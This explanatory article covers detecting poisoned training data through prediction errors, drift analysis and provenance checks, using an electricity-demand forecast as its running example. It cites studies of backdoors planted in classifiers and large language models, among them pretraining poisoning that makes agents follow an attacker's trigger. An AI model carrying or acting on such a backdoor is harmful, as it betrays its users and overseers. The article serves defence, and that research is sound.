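# Detecting Poisoned Training Data by Comparing Model Predictions with Historical Data

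## Poisoned training data and prediction error

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition, alteration or removal of training data to change how a model behaves. Spam filters, demand forecasting models and large language models all learn from past records, so poisoning becomes possible when an outsider can tamper with some of those records. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms.

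One way to look for poisoned training data is to compare a model's predictions with the historical record and examine where and why they disagree. Clean data, meaning data that nobody has tampered with, still contain faulty meter readings, typing mistakes and ordinary noise. Much of the difficulty is in distinguishing these from sabotage.

### How records steer a model

Take a model that predicts a town's hourly electricity demand from the temperature and the time of day. Its training data are past hours, each with a temperature, a time and the number of megawatts the town drew. During training, a computer tries out a prediction rule on these hours and turns each gap between prediction and record into a number, the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. It then adjusts the rule to make the total loss as small as it can. For numerical forecasts the usual loss is the square of the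 gap. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the general procedure as a search for the rule $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda \rho(f)$$

Here $x$ is the inputs, $y$ is the recorded answer and $\ell$ is the loss. The term $\rho(f)$ measures the complexity of the rule $f$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that complexity is penalised. The penalty discourages the model from memorising quirks of its training set.

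The whole first term comes from the records, so anyone who can write records can change what training minimizes. Suppose the history holds 50 evenings at six o'clock and 5°C, with an average demand of 100 megawatts. Under squared loss, and with no other information, the best single prediction is the average, 100. If someone adds 30 megawatts to five of those records, the average rises to 103, and so does the prediction for every future evening at that hour and temperature. Five records can shift the prediction this much because squaring gives large errors so much weight. A record 30 megawatts from the prediction adds 900 to the total, as much as 225 records that are each off by 2.

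Many learning methods rely on the assumption that the data a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. If so, a model with small errors on past data should also have small errors on future data. Barreno and colleagues trace the methods' vulnerability to poisoned data to this assumption. Real data often violate it even without an attacker, and an attacker with some control over the training set can violate it deliberately. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, a popular statistical spam filter, useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages.

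### Reading a prediction error

Now suppose the town's model was trained on trusted historical data. On ordinary hours, its errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 megawatts. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds are smaller than 2 megawatts and about 95% are smaller than 4. For one hour, the model predicts 100 megawatts, but the recorded value is 109.

The residual is the recorded value minus the predicted value, here +9 megawatts, or 4.5 standard deviations. The squared loss on the same record is 81, compared with an average of 4 on ordinary hours. Unlike the squared loss, the residual shows the direction of the error, which matters when a whole run of records is off in the same direction. A spam filter's labels can't be subtracted, so only the loss is available. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct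 label. The loss is 0.01 if that probability was 99%, and 4.6 if it was 1%.

These numbers mean little without a baseline, which is a description of normal behaviour that an analyst derives from historical data and compares with new data or a new model. In the town example, the baseline consists of a reference model fitted to past hours and that model's usual error of about 2 megawatts. If the usual error were 8 megawatts, a residual of 9 would not be suspicious.

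Someone then has to choose a threshold, the size of error above which the check flags a record. A threshold of 6 megawatts flags the 109, but it also produces false alarms, which are clean records that the check flags. On the bell curve, about 0.27% of clean errors exceed three standard deviations, or about 24 hours a year. Real forecast errors tend to include more extreme values than the bell curve predicts, so 24 is probably too low. A miss is a poisoned record that the check doesn't flag. If an attacker adds 5 megawatts to a batch of ordinary records, the 6-megawatt threshold misses about 69% of them, because it catches only those whose natural error is already more than 1 megawatt in the same direction. Lowering the threshold to 4 megawatts reduces the misses to 31% but raises the false alarms to about 400 a year.

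False alarms take up an analyst's time and can also harm the training data. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* lists as a drawback that such methods can discard legitimate but unusual examples, leaving the data poorer and less varied. In the town, the unusual hours are likely to be heatwaves and cold snaps, when a good forecast matters most.

A residual of 9 also has several possible causes. Someone may have altered the record, the meter may have failed, the town may have gained a factory, or the reference model may have learned from altered data.

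### Three aims of poisoning

An attacker may only want to make the model perform badly. The town's forecasts would then be wrong at all hours, until the utility stopped using them. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and consider it usually detectable, because it worsens the standard performance measures that operators already monitor.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on chosen cases. The town's forecast might stay right all year except on the coldest evenings, when it comes out 10 megawatts too low. If there are 20 such hours in a year, the typical error over the whole year rises from 2.00 megawatts to about 2.06, which is too small a change to notice in an annual summary. Barreno and colleagues describe one attacker who trains a spam filter to let a coming campaign through and another who trains it to block a certain legitimate message. Nelson and colleagues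 carried out the blocking attack and kept their simulated victims from receiving specific emails.

Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For the town, the trigger might be an odd sequence of temperature readings that the attacker can feed in when they choose. The forecasts look normal until then.

A small experiment by Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, shows how differently these aims affect ordinary test results. They trained three standard classifiers on 8,000 images and tested them on 2,000 clean ones. In one condition, they gave some training images wrong labels at random, a crude way of making a model worse in general. In another, they planted a backdoor. The results below are for handwritten digits, with 20% of the training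 images poisoned.

| Classifier | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, wrong labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

The backdoor worked almost every time and lowered accuracy by about a point at most. On a harder set of clothing images, the largest drop was 3.3 points. The random forest in the bottom row, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one point of accuracy when trained on the wrong labels, so even crude poisoning does not always show in the accuracy figure. These are small, old-fashioned models, and few attackers will control a fifth of a training set, so the contrast between the columns is more informative than the exact figures. Searching for large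 errors can also miss backdoor records, because a model can learn them so well that their loss is low.

### Where poisoning is a practical concern

The obvious candidates are systems that keep learning from data supplied by outsiders, such as sensor networks. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors that guard industrial plants against cyberattack. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its signals shift over time. An attacker who can influence the sensors during retraining can train the detector to accept a later attack.

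Electricity operators use load forecasts to decide which power stations to run and how much power each should produce. Talagala, in *Forecasting* (2020), notes that false data can make these forecasts too high and lead to needless spending on upgrades and maintenance. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a paper on threats to power grids, cites work in which Liang and colleagues altered training records of demand, of temperature, and of both together. The forecasts proved vulnerable in all three cases, even with detectors in place. A utility that checks only its demand records can therefore miss tampering with its temperature records. Deliberate tampering can also be much more extensive than accidental error. According to Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, most existing methods for fitting a model to partly corrupted data perform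 well when the corrupted share is low, but many fail at the higher shares that an attack on a power grid may cause.

Poisoning a tiny share of the text collected from the web can be enough to compromise a model trained on it. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, reports a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a large language model. Anand explains that a few hundred files are hard to find because the training collections are so large and mixed. Almost every document in such a collection is unusual in some respect, and it is not obvious what baseline to compare it with. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on web-style text, 0.1% of it poisoned,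 and then used clean data to train them as software agents. The agents behaved normally on clean inputs, but when the trigger appeared, the largest of them did what the attacker wanted about 92% of the time.

Most of this evidence comes from researchers attacking their own systems, but spam filtering supplies a documented case from outside the laboratory. Gmail's filter learns in part from users who report messages as spam or not spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account from inside Google's anti-abuse work, describes spammers who reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The case is good evidence that attackers try this, but it is weak evidence of how well they succeed because Bursztein gives no figure for how much they changed the filter. Vassilev and colleagues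 list it with two others: Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, and VirusTotal, a malware-sharing service that received doctored samples of a ransomware family. All three systems kept learning after release from whatever the public sent them.

### Three comparisons

"Comparing predictions with history" can mean several things, depending on which part of the system the defender is prepared to trust.

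If the old records are trustworthy and the new ones are not, the defender can test the new records against a model fitted to the old ones. The utility fits a reference model to its records up to last December and compares each new hourly record with the model's prediction before adding it to the training set. The record of 109 megawatts is an example. This check works on single records and can stop a bad one before it does any harm, but it depends on the old records being sound and the town still behaving as it used to.

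The defender may instead suspect a newly trained model and test it on past cases with known answers. Bursztein recommends two versions of this test for spam filters. One is a "golden dataset" of attacks and normal messages that a new classifier must predict accurately before it goes into service. The other is to run the new classifier beside its predecessor on the same traffic and see how much their results differ. The town could hold 2,000 well-verified hours out of training, retrain the model with last month's records included, and have both the old and new versions predict those hours. If the typical error rises from 2 megawatts to 3, last month's records become suspect, although the test does not show which ones caused the increase. The test also covers only the situations that the held-out hours contain. If they include no very cold evenings, the test will miss poisoning that distorts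 forecasts only on such evenings. It will also miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test data, which is why the backdoored classifiers in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment appeared normal on clean images.

When any part of the historical data could be poisoned, the defender can train separate models on different parts of it and compare their predictions. Vassilev and colleagues credit an early procedure of this kind to Cretu and colleagues, who let models trained on different subsets of network traffic vote on which data to keep. In the town example, suppose the defender trains five models, each on one year of records. For a 6 p.m. hour at 5°C, four of them predict between 99 and 101 megawatts and the fifth predicts 107. The fifth year's evening records then need a closer look, though the town may simply have used more power that year. The method depends on the poison being spread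 unevenly across the years. If an attacker alters the same share of every year's records in the same way, all five models shift together and still agree.

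## From a large prediction error to a finding of manipulation

When the town's meter records 109 megawatts and the reference model predicts 100, the utility knows only that two numbers disagree. To conclude that someone altered the record, it needs an argument with at least four premises:

1. The utility fitted the reference model to clean data.
2. The relation that the model learned between temperature, time and demand still holds.
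3. The error is larger than ordinary noise would produce.
4. Tampering explains the error better than a broken meter, a typing mistake or a rare event does.

A residual of +9 looks the same whichever of these is false.

It is hard to verify that historical data is clean, because someone who can alter this month's records may also have been able to alter last year's. A model fitted to altered records can predict the altered values and flag the clean ones. Suspect historical data requires separate methods, so we assume for now that the old records are sound.

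The learned relation can stop holding because of changes in the town, however good the utility's security is. A new factory, a switch to electric heating or a public holiday missing from the model's calendar will produce large errors in records that nobody has manipulated. This is probably the most serious objection in practice, because towns change all the time.

The usual error of 2 megawatts is a figure for the whole year, but noise usually varies over the year. Suppose the model's errors on very cold evenings have a standard deviation of 4 megawatts because its training data include few such evenings. A residual of 9 megawatts is then 2.25 standard deviations instead of 4.5, and if the errors follow a bell curve, about one clean cold evening in 40 will have an error at least that large. The utility can measure the noise separately for each kind of hour, but it will have few past errors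 to use for the rare kinds.

Even an error too large for noise leaves several suspects. Suppose an engineer thinks, before seeing the residual, that a meter fault is five times as likely as tampering. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the comparison afterwards:

$$\frac{P(\text{tampering}\mid\text{error})}{P(\text{fault}\mid\text{error})}=\frac{P(\text{error}\mid\text{tampering})}{P(\text{error}\mid\text{fault})}\times\frac{P(\text{tampering})}{P(\text{fault})}$$

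If tampering and faults produce errors of this size equally often, the first fraction on the right is 1, and a fault is still five times as likely as tampering. The error has made both explanations far more probable, but it hasn't helped the engineer choose between them. That requires evidence that would appear more often under one explanation than the other. The size of the error seldom qualifies, because an attacker can choose it.

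Inferring that a record is clean because its prediction error is small requires another premise, that tampering with the record would have produced a large error. None of the four premises above implies this. They can all be true while an attacker keeps each change below the threshold or plants records that the model predicts well.

### How many flags are right

When poisoned records are rare, even a good test can produce mostly false alarms. If 1,000 of a million records are poisoned, a test that catches 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones will flag 900 poisoned records and 9,990 of the 999,000 clean ones. About 8% of the 10,890 flags will be right.

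The 90% and the 1% are properties of the test. The 8% depends just as much on how common poisoning is:

| Poisoned records per million | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The defender doesn't know which row applies, and counting the flags may not be enough to tell. If the false-alarm rate is exactly 1%, a million clean records would produce about 10,000 flags, so 10,890 is a clear excess. But if a cold winter has pushed the rate up to 1.09%, a million clean records would produce about 10,900.

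Proportions this low occur in practice. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST (2025) describes work by Apruzzese and colleagues on a commercial phishing-page detector that sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers identified 100 deliberate attempts to fool the detector, or about 2%. Those attempts targeted a finished model rather than its training data, so the case is only a parallel.

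A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose each test flags 90% of poisoned records and 1% of clean ones, and the defender acts only on records that both flag. Out of 1,000 poisoned records and about a million clean ones, both tests would flag 810 poisoned records and about 100 clean ones, so 89% of the records they both flag would be poisoned. Two models fitted to the same history don't make unrelated mistakes, because both will be wrong about the same heatwave.

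### Drift that looks like an attack

Drift is the main honest reason for a long run of large errors. The joint distribution of the inputs $x$ and the answers $y$ splits into two factors:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes real drift, in which $p(y\mid x)$ changes, from virtual drift, in which only $p(x)$ changes. If households buy air conditioners and demand on a 30°C afternoon rises by 20 megawatts, the drift is real. It is virtual if the summer has more 30°C afternoons but demand on each is the same as usual. Virtual drift can still cause false alarms, because the town's model may have seen few hot afternoons and predict them badly.

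The distinction affects what the utility does next, because its old records are still a good guide after virtual drift. *FedDAA* (2025), a paper on training one model across many participants, adds label drift. This is a change in the mix of answers, such as a rise in the share of mail that is spam. The paper criticises existing methods for often mistaking virtual and label drift for real drift and discarding historical data that could still be useful.

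A utility also cannot avoid the problem by watching the inputs instead of the errors. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting network attacks, points out that the relation a model relies on can change while the observed distribution of the data stays the same. The change may then show only in the model's errors.

The lockdowns of spring 2020 are a hard case. Governments closed offices, schools and many factories, and electricity demand fell in many countries. Suppose the town's demand on weekday mornings was 15 megawatts below the prediction for weeks. The historical data was clean, and the errors were much larger than the noise. They all had the same sign, as they would if someone were deliberately trying to lower the forecasts. The only false premise was that the old relation still held, and the utility could not have discovered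 this from the demand records alone.

If a utility mistakes the fall in demand for an attack and rejects the new records, it will keep forecasting demand from empty offices. Korycki and Krawczyk give the pandemic as an example of a time when models needed daily updates. But if the utility accepts any sustained fall as drift, it will also retrain on an attacker's records.

Drift detectors, which monitor a stream of data for change, can make this second mistake automatically. Many of them track the model's errors and signal at two levels. At the warning level, the system starts storing recent records and training a new model on them in the background. At the drift level, it replaces the old model with the new one. If an attacker caused the errors, the new model will have been trained partly on the attacker's records.

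Korycki and Krawczyk use the term "adversarial concept drift" for poisoning that simulates a change in the data. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, had used a similar term for attackers who change their behaviour to evade a trained classifier. Korycki and Krawczyk applied the idea to training data and described two forms of it. In the first, an attacker scatters isolated bad records through the stream, which mostly distorts or slows the model's adjustment to real drift. In the second, the attacker inserts groups of records that are consistent with one another and so resemble a genuine new pattern. Filters for odd records tend to miss these groups, which can set off a drift alarm by themselves. In both cases, experts may spend their limited time labelling the attacker's records.

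Their own detector tries to follow real drift while giving suspect records less influence. It is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress records and rebuild them. Records like those it has learned from come back nearly intact, and unfamiliar ones come back distorted. For a record with inputs $x_i$ and a class label, the distortion is

$$R=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\tilde{x}_i)^2+\sum_k (c_k-\tilde{c}_k)^2}$$

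where $c_k$ is 1 for the record's own class and 0 for the others, and the tildes mark rebuilt values. The detector averages $R$ over small batches, so that a single odd record can't set off an alarm, and follows the trend of the averages. If the trend up to one batch no longer helps to forecast the trend at the next, it signals drift.

Two additions are meant to protect the network from poisoned data. One limits how much records with extreme losses can change it during training. The other is a noise model that switches off individual inputs when they look corrupted.

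Korycki and Krawczyk compared their detector with five established ones on 12 data streams, half artificial and half real, of one million to 9.6 million records each. They poisoned the streams by altering 5% to 25% of the records or by inserting 10 to 100 small blocks of artificial records. On their own measure of robustness, their detector ranked first on all 12 streams against both forms of poisoning, and it did so again when only 5% to 30% of the records had labels. The scores themselves are hard to interpret, because the printed formula defines a loss, yet they count higher scores as better. Without its two additions, a limit on extreme records and a noise model, the same network did only slightly better than the older detectors. The limit helped more against scattered poison, and the noise model helped more against coherent blocks.

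This is good evidence that a detector can be made more resistant to poison, but weaker evidence that one can tell drift from attack. The tests measured how well a classifier performed when paired with each detector, not how often the detector identified the cause of a change. Korycki and Krawczyk's detector has no output for "attack", and it depends on their stated assumption that real drift becomes increasingly present as the stream goes on, while attacks come and go and make up a small share of the records. The lockdown fits that description of real drift, but a patient attacker could make poison fit it too. The researchers also made all the poison themselves, with no opponent adapting to the detector. NIST describes how defences against a related attack, in which the attacker disguises inputs to a finished model, repeatedly passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks. Poison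 detectors warrant the same suspicion until they have been tested against determined attackers.

Later work gives more grounds for caution. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, showed that commonly used detectors can miss real drift, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that nothing has changed. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, trained five classifiers on traffic from internet-connected devices and ran an error-based drift detector on their output. They counted the alarms after giving wrong labels to none, 40% or all of the training records:

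| Classifier | Alarms, clean labels | Alarms, 40% wrong | Alarms, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Adaptive random forest | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Streaming random patches | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0 | 15 | 10 |

Only the last two rows show roughly what a defender would hope for. For the adaptive random forest, poisoning 40% of the labels cut the number of alarms from 13 to 3. The two Hoeffding trees are a poor test because their accuracy was 94.2% with or without the 40% poisoning, and their other scores match those of a classifier that puts every record in the most common class, so the detector had no change in their predictions to react to. In another run, Nwokoye and colleagues added random errors to the inputs of 40% of the records. The detector then raised 24 alarms for leveraging bagging, one of them on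 a poisoned record. Some mismatch between alarms and poisoned records is natural, since the detector reacts to a build-up of errors and not to one record. Nwokoye and colleagues have not yet repeated the runs, so small differences between the counts mean little. They also warn against reading an alarm as conclusive proof of poisoning.

### Evidence that separates the causes

If the aim is only to protect the model, the cause of an anomaly may not matter. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) proposes an alarm for systems in which several participants, such as hospitals with different scanners, train one model and share only their updates to it. The alarm responds to unusual updates, whether they come from an attacker, labelling errors or a change in a participant's data. This is a reasonable way to guard the shared model, but a hospital would need to investigate further to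 know whether to fix a technical problem or report an attack.

To find the cause, an investigator can begin with provenance, the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. For a demand reading, this might include the meter, its firmware version, the account that uploaded the file and the time of the upload. Suppose a tenth of the town's meters run one firmware version, and five unrelated bad readings all come from those meters. The probability of this happening by chance is about one in 100,000. If the investigator tried 50 ways of grouping the meters before finding this one, the probability is nearer one in 2,000, which is still small. Drift across the whole town is then a poor explanation, but faulty firmware would explain the pattern as well as hacked firmware would.

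*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a test that uses the provenance of training data to detect poisoning. The method sorts untrusted records into groups with a common origin, such as one device or one account. It trains the model once with each group and once without it, then compares the two versions on trusted records. If the model does better without the group, the group is removed. The damage is easier to see in a whole group than in a single record, and the method needs far fewer rounds of training than testing every record separately.

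When no trusted records exist, they set aside half of each group's records for evaluation and exclude the suspect group from both training and evaluation. A small simulation shows why. They mixed 200 sound records with 30 poisoned ones and split the mixture into training and evaluation halves. Removing the poisoned records from the training half moved the model's dividing line from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the true value of 0. But measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the poisoned records in the evaluation half now counted as mistakes. Removing those as well raised measured accuracy to 93%.

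In the main simulation, 200 poisoned records among 1,000 lowered an undefended model's accuracy by about 20 points. The method needed at least 120 trusted records to help, and with 280 its filtering was close to perfect. But with 100 records per device, it stopped helping once the attacker controlled half of the devices. With 50 records per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, it reduced accuracy to 83.4%, from 85.8% with no defence, probably because it threw out sound groups.

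Baracaldo and colleagues also assume that nobody can forge the provenance records. In their experiments, compromised devices sent only poisoned data and honest devices sent only clean data, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart than they would be in a real town. The method would also remove records from a broken meter, because they make predictions worse too, so removal alone does not show that someone manipulated the data deliberately.

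Another kind of evidence is an independent source for the same quantity. Supply and demand on a power grid have to balance from moment to moment, so the output of the power stations, after allowing for losses and for power traded with other regions, is a second measurement of demand. If the meters show a fall and the power stations don't, the fall is probably not real. The two sources have to be independent, because two files exported from the same database will agree even if someone has altered the database.

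Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested such checks in *Distributed Denial of Science*, using AI agents as the auditors. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro research questions on five topics, from hiring discrimination to self-driving car safety, and placed an altered copy of a real dataset where the agents could find it. The agents were asked to analyse the data, not train on it, so the study applies to poisoned training data only by analogy.

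With a plain request, the agents flagged the altered dataset in 8% of 150 runs. In another 150 runs, the researchers told the agents to think like a rigorous scientist and do an audit. The audit covered the papers that cite a dataset, signs of use such as downloads, statistical anomalies, agreement with related datasets and possible deliberate manipulation. The agents flagged the altered dataset in 77% of those runs.

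Gyevnár and colleagues also calculated which checks drove the agents' verdicts. A worse score for inconsistency with related datasets multiplied the odds of a high-risk rating by about 648. The equivalent odds ratios were about 145 for statistical anomalies, 33 for citing papers and 30 for signs of use. The ratios measure each check's association with the agents' own ratings, not with whether the datasets were poisoned, so an agent that relied heavily on a worthless check would produce an equally large ratio.

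The agents flagged the altered dataset in 77% of runs and rejected a sound one in three cases, or 2%. Those sound datasets contained real statistical oddities, which the agents weighted too heavily when combining the five checks. If the same detection and false-alarm rates held in a collection where one dataset in 1,000 is poisoned, only about 4% of the rejections would be correct.

The agents also had trouble inferring manipulation from an anomaly. In the study's first 450 runs, which included no audit, they flagged the altered data in only 6%, and in most of those cases they attributed the problem to a mistake in method or reporting. With the audit, they identified deliberate manipulation in 59% of runs. A disagreement between two sources also doesn't show which one is wrong. In some of the runs without an audit, an agent that had both versions of a dataset doubted the genuine one because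 the notes supplied with the altered copy criticised it.

Timing and access bear more directly on intent. Tampering can begin only after someone gains access to the data, while meter faults and drift in people's behavior don't depend on access. If the errors start an hour after a new contractor account first logs in, or someone edited the file three weeks after the readings in it were taken, faults and drift become poor explanations. The utility should also work out who could have written to the bad records. If no single account could reach all of them, tampering would have taken several people or a breach of the central database. Suspicious logs are stronger evidence of tampering than clean logs are of its absence, because an insider with legitimate access may leave nothing unusual in the logs and an intruder may have edited them.

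In the lockdown case, checks like these could have quickly shown that the general fall in meter readings was real. The power stations' output fell too, neighbouring towns saw the same fall, and it began when the closures did. But the closures don't account for every record. If they explain a drop of about 15% across the town and readings from one substation fall by 40%, the larger drop still needs explaining. The substation may serve a closed factory, or someone may have altered its readings and used the upheaval as cover.

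### What to do with flagged records

The utility should quarantine flagged records, rather than delete them, until it knows what caused the prediction errors. Quarantine keeps the records out of training but preserves them, with their provenance, until someone has checked them. In the example of the million records, deletion would remove 9,990 clean records along with 900 poisoned ones. Quarantine is easy to reverse, so it takes little evidence to justify, far less than an accusation of manipulation does.

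Official guidance concentrates on making those checks possible. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published an information sheet, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), recommends it to, among others, owners and operators of critical infrastructure, which would include an electricity utility. The sheet follows the six stages of an AI system's life in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It lists malicious changes to data as a risk from the collection stage onwards, but drift only once the system is in use, so an alarm from then on could indicate either.

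The agencies advise organisations to verify a dataset before taking it in and to deal with any abnormalities. They add that "suspicious data should not be stored". Following that advice literally would destroy the evidence an investigator needs. It makes more sense if it applies only to the training database and a sealed copy of the suspicious data is kept elsewhere.

They recommend cryptographic hashes for data that an organisation has accepted. These are short codes computed from a file, and they change if anyone alters the file. They also recommend that whoever makes a revision sign it digitally, and that changes be recorded in a ledger that allows additions but no edits, so that a corrected reading becomes a new entry beside the old one. The utility can then find out who changed a record and when.

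These measures protect data only after someone signs it. A hacked meter that sends false readings will still produce a file with a valid signature. The agencies similarly note that content credentials, a form of signed metadata for images and other media, can help show where an item came from but can't establish by themselves that the content is true.

The order of the checks depends mostly on how long each one takes. Comparing hashes takes seconds, and comparing the readings with the power stations' output takes perhaps an hour. Going through access logs takes longer, and sending an engineer to a substation may take a day. A record found to be sound goes back into the training set, ideally with a note of the cause, so that the next heatwave or holiday doesn't set off the same alarm. If the meter was faulty, the utility can enter a corrected value from another source.

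If the utility finds tampering after it has already trained on the records, deleting the altered records from the database doesn't change the model. The utility has to go back to the data as it stood before the first altered record, add the later records it has verified, and retrain. An append-only ledger makes this possible as long as the old entries still exist. The agencies accept that organisations may need to delete older material that is no longer relevant, but the utility should keep its history for longer than tampering is likely to stay hidden.

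Restoring an earlier version of a model also discards whatever the model had correctly learned since then. If a utility had gone back to its February model in May 2020, it would have removed the influence of any tampered lockdown records, but it would also have gone back to forecasting demand for full offices. Its forecasts would have stayed wrong until it had checked enough of the spring's readings against the power stations' output to retrain the model.

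## Testing new records against a model of the past

If the utility trusts its old records, it can check each new reading against a reference model before adding it to the training set. It subtracts the prediction from the reading, divides the difference by the model's usual error size for that hour and season, and compares the result with a threshold.

### The standardised residual

The reference model can be simple. Many load forecasters start from the "vanilla model", the benchmark in the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2012. It is a linear regression with 289 inputs, according to *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2022). The inputs include a steady trend, the hour, the weekday, the month, and the temperature with its square and cube. The temperature terms let the model follow demand that rises in both cold and hot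 weather. Other inputs let the effect of temperature differ by hour and by month.

The check runs after the hour has passed, so the utility can use the recorded temperature instead of a forecast that may be wrong. It then has to protect the temperature record too. *Data Poisoning* describes work in which weather data falsified by as little as one degree could make demand forecasts much too high or too low.

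The standardised residual is

$$z=\frac{y-\hat{y}}{s_{h,m}}$$

where $y$ is the reading, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $s_{h,m}$ is the standard deviation of past errors at hour $h$ in month $m$. The reading of 109 megawatts, against a prediction of 100, scores 4.5 in an ordinary hour, when the standard deviation is 2, and 2.25 on a very cold evening, when it is 4.

Good evidence supports scaling by hour and season. In *Probabilistic electric load forecasting*, Xie (2016) fitted three regression models to the demand of a North Carolina electricity cooperative and tested whether each year's errors followed a bell curve. Tested as a single group, a year's errors passed in only one of 18 cases (three models over six years). Xie then split each year's errors into 288 groups, one for each combination of month and hour. On average, between 73% and 78% of these groups passed, depending on the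 model.

That result slightly overstates how well the errors fit a bell curve, because each group holds only about 30 errors and a test on so few values often misses a moderate departure. Even so, about a quarter of the groups failed the test, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance alone.

Small groups also make the divisor unreliable. A standard deviation estimated from 30 normally distributed errors is typically off by about 13%, so a score that should be 4.5 could easily come out as 4.0 or 5.2. The utility can make the estimate more reliable by combining several years or by pooling neighbouring hours that behave alike. It should take the errors from hours the model was not fitted to, since models usually predict their own training records better than new ones.

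### Choosing the threshold

On a bell curve, a limit of 3 produces about 24 false alarms a year. If an engineer has time to investigate only ten, the limit should be about 3.25.

These counts depend heavily on how well the bell curve describes rare errors. Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a standard example of a curve with more extreme values, puts 1.17% of errors beyond 6 megawatts when scaled to the same standard deviation of 2 megawatts. That would produce about 103 false alarms a year instead of 24.

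The gap between the two curves widens for larger errors. Under the bell curve, a clean reading would differ from the prediction by 9 megawatts or more about once in 17 years. Under the t distribution, this would happen about 19 times a year. To choose between the curves, the utility has to look at the largest errors of past years, because the curves are much alike for typical errors, which make up most of the data.

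### Thresholds without a bell curve

The utility can also skip the curve and rank the new error among the old ones. It collects standardised residuals from $n$ past hours that were not used to fit the model and counts how many are at least as large as the new one, ignoring their signs. The conformal p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ |z_i|\ge |z_{\text{new}}|\}}{1+n}$$

Suppose the utility has a full year of 8,760 past scores, and ten of them are 4.5 or larger. The p-value for the reading of 109 is then 11/8,761, or about 0.13%. If the utility flags every reading with a p-value of 0.27% or less, it should expect no more than about 24 false alarms a year, however the errors are distributed.

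If the new reading is clean, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ errors, so its chance of being among the largest $k$ is $k/(n+1)$. The extra one in the numerator counts the new error itself.

This argument assumes that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent errors from an unchanging process meet this condition. If a new factory opens in January, the errors are no longer exchangeable, because each later error is more likely to rank near the top. Errors from the hours used to train the model also violate the condition, because they tend to be smaller than errors from other hours.

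Errors in neighbouring hours are similar, so an hour on the second day of a heatwave is not like an hour drawn at random from the year. The yearly total of false alarms may still be near 24, but most of them could occur in one week. The guarantee is also an average over all hours, so if the scaling is poor, false alarms can be far more common on cold evenings than on mild afternoons.

Ranking needs many past errors. With 30 errors from one month and hour, the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or 3.2%, so the check could never flag anything at a limit of 0.27%. That limit requires at least 370 errors, which is a good reason to standardise the residuals first and then rank them all together.

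The past errors also have to be reasonably clean. If broken meters left 23 enormous errors in the year of past scores, no smaller error could reach a p-value of 0.27%, so the check would flag none of them. Enormous errors also weaken a bell-curve threshold, because they inflate the standard deviation.

A p-value of 0.13% is not the probability that the reading is clean, which also depends on how common tampering is. The guarantee does not limit how many poisoned records the check misses.

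### Evidence from electricity forecasting

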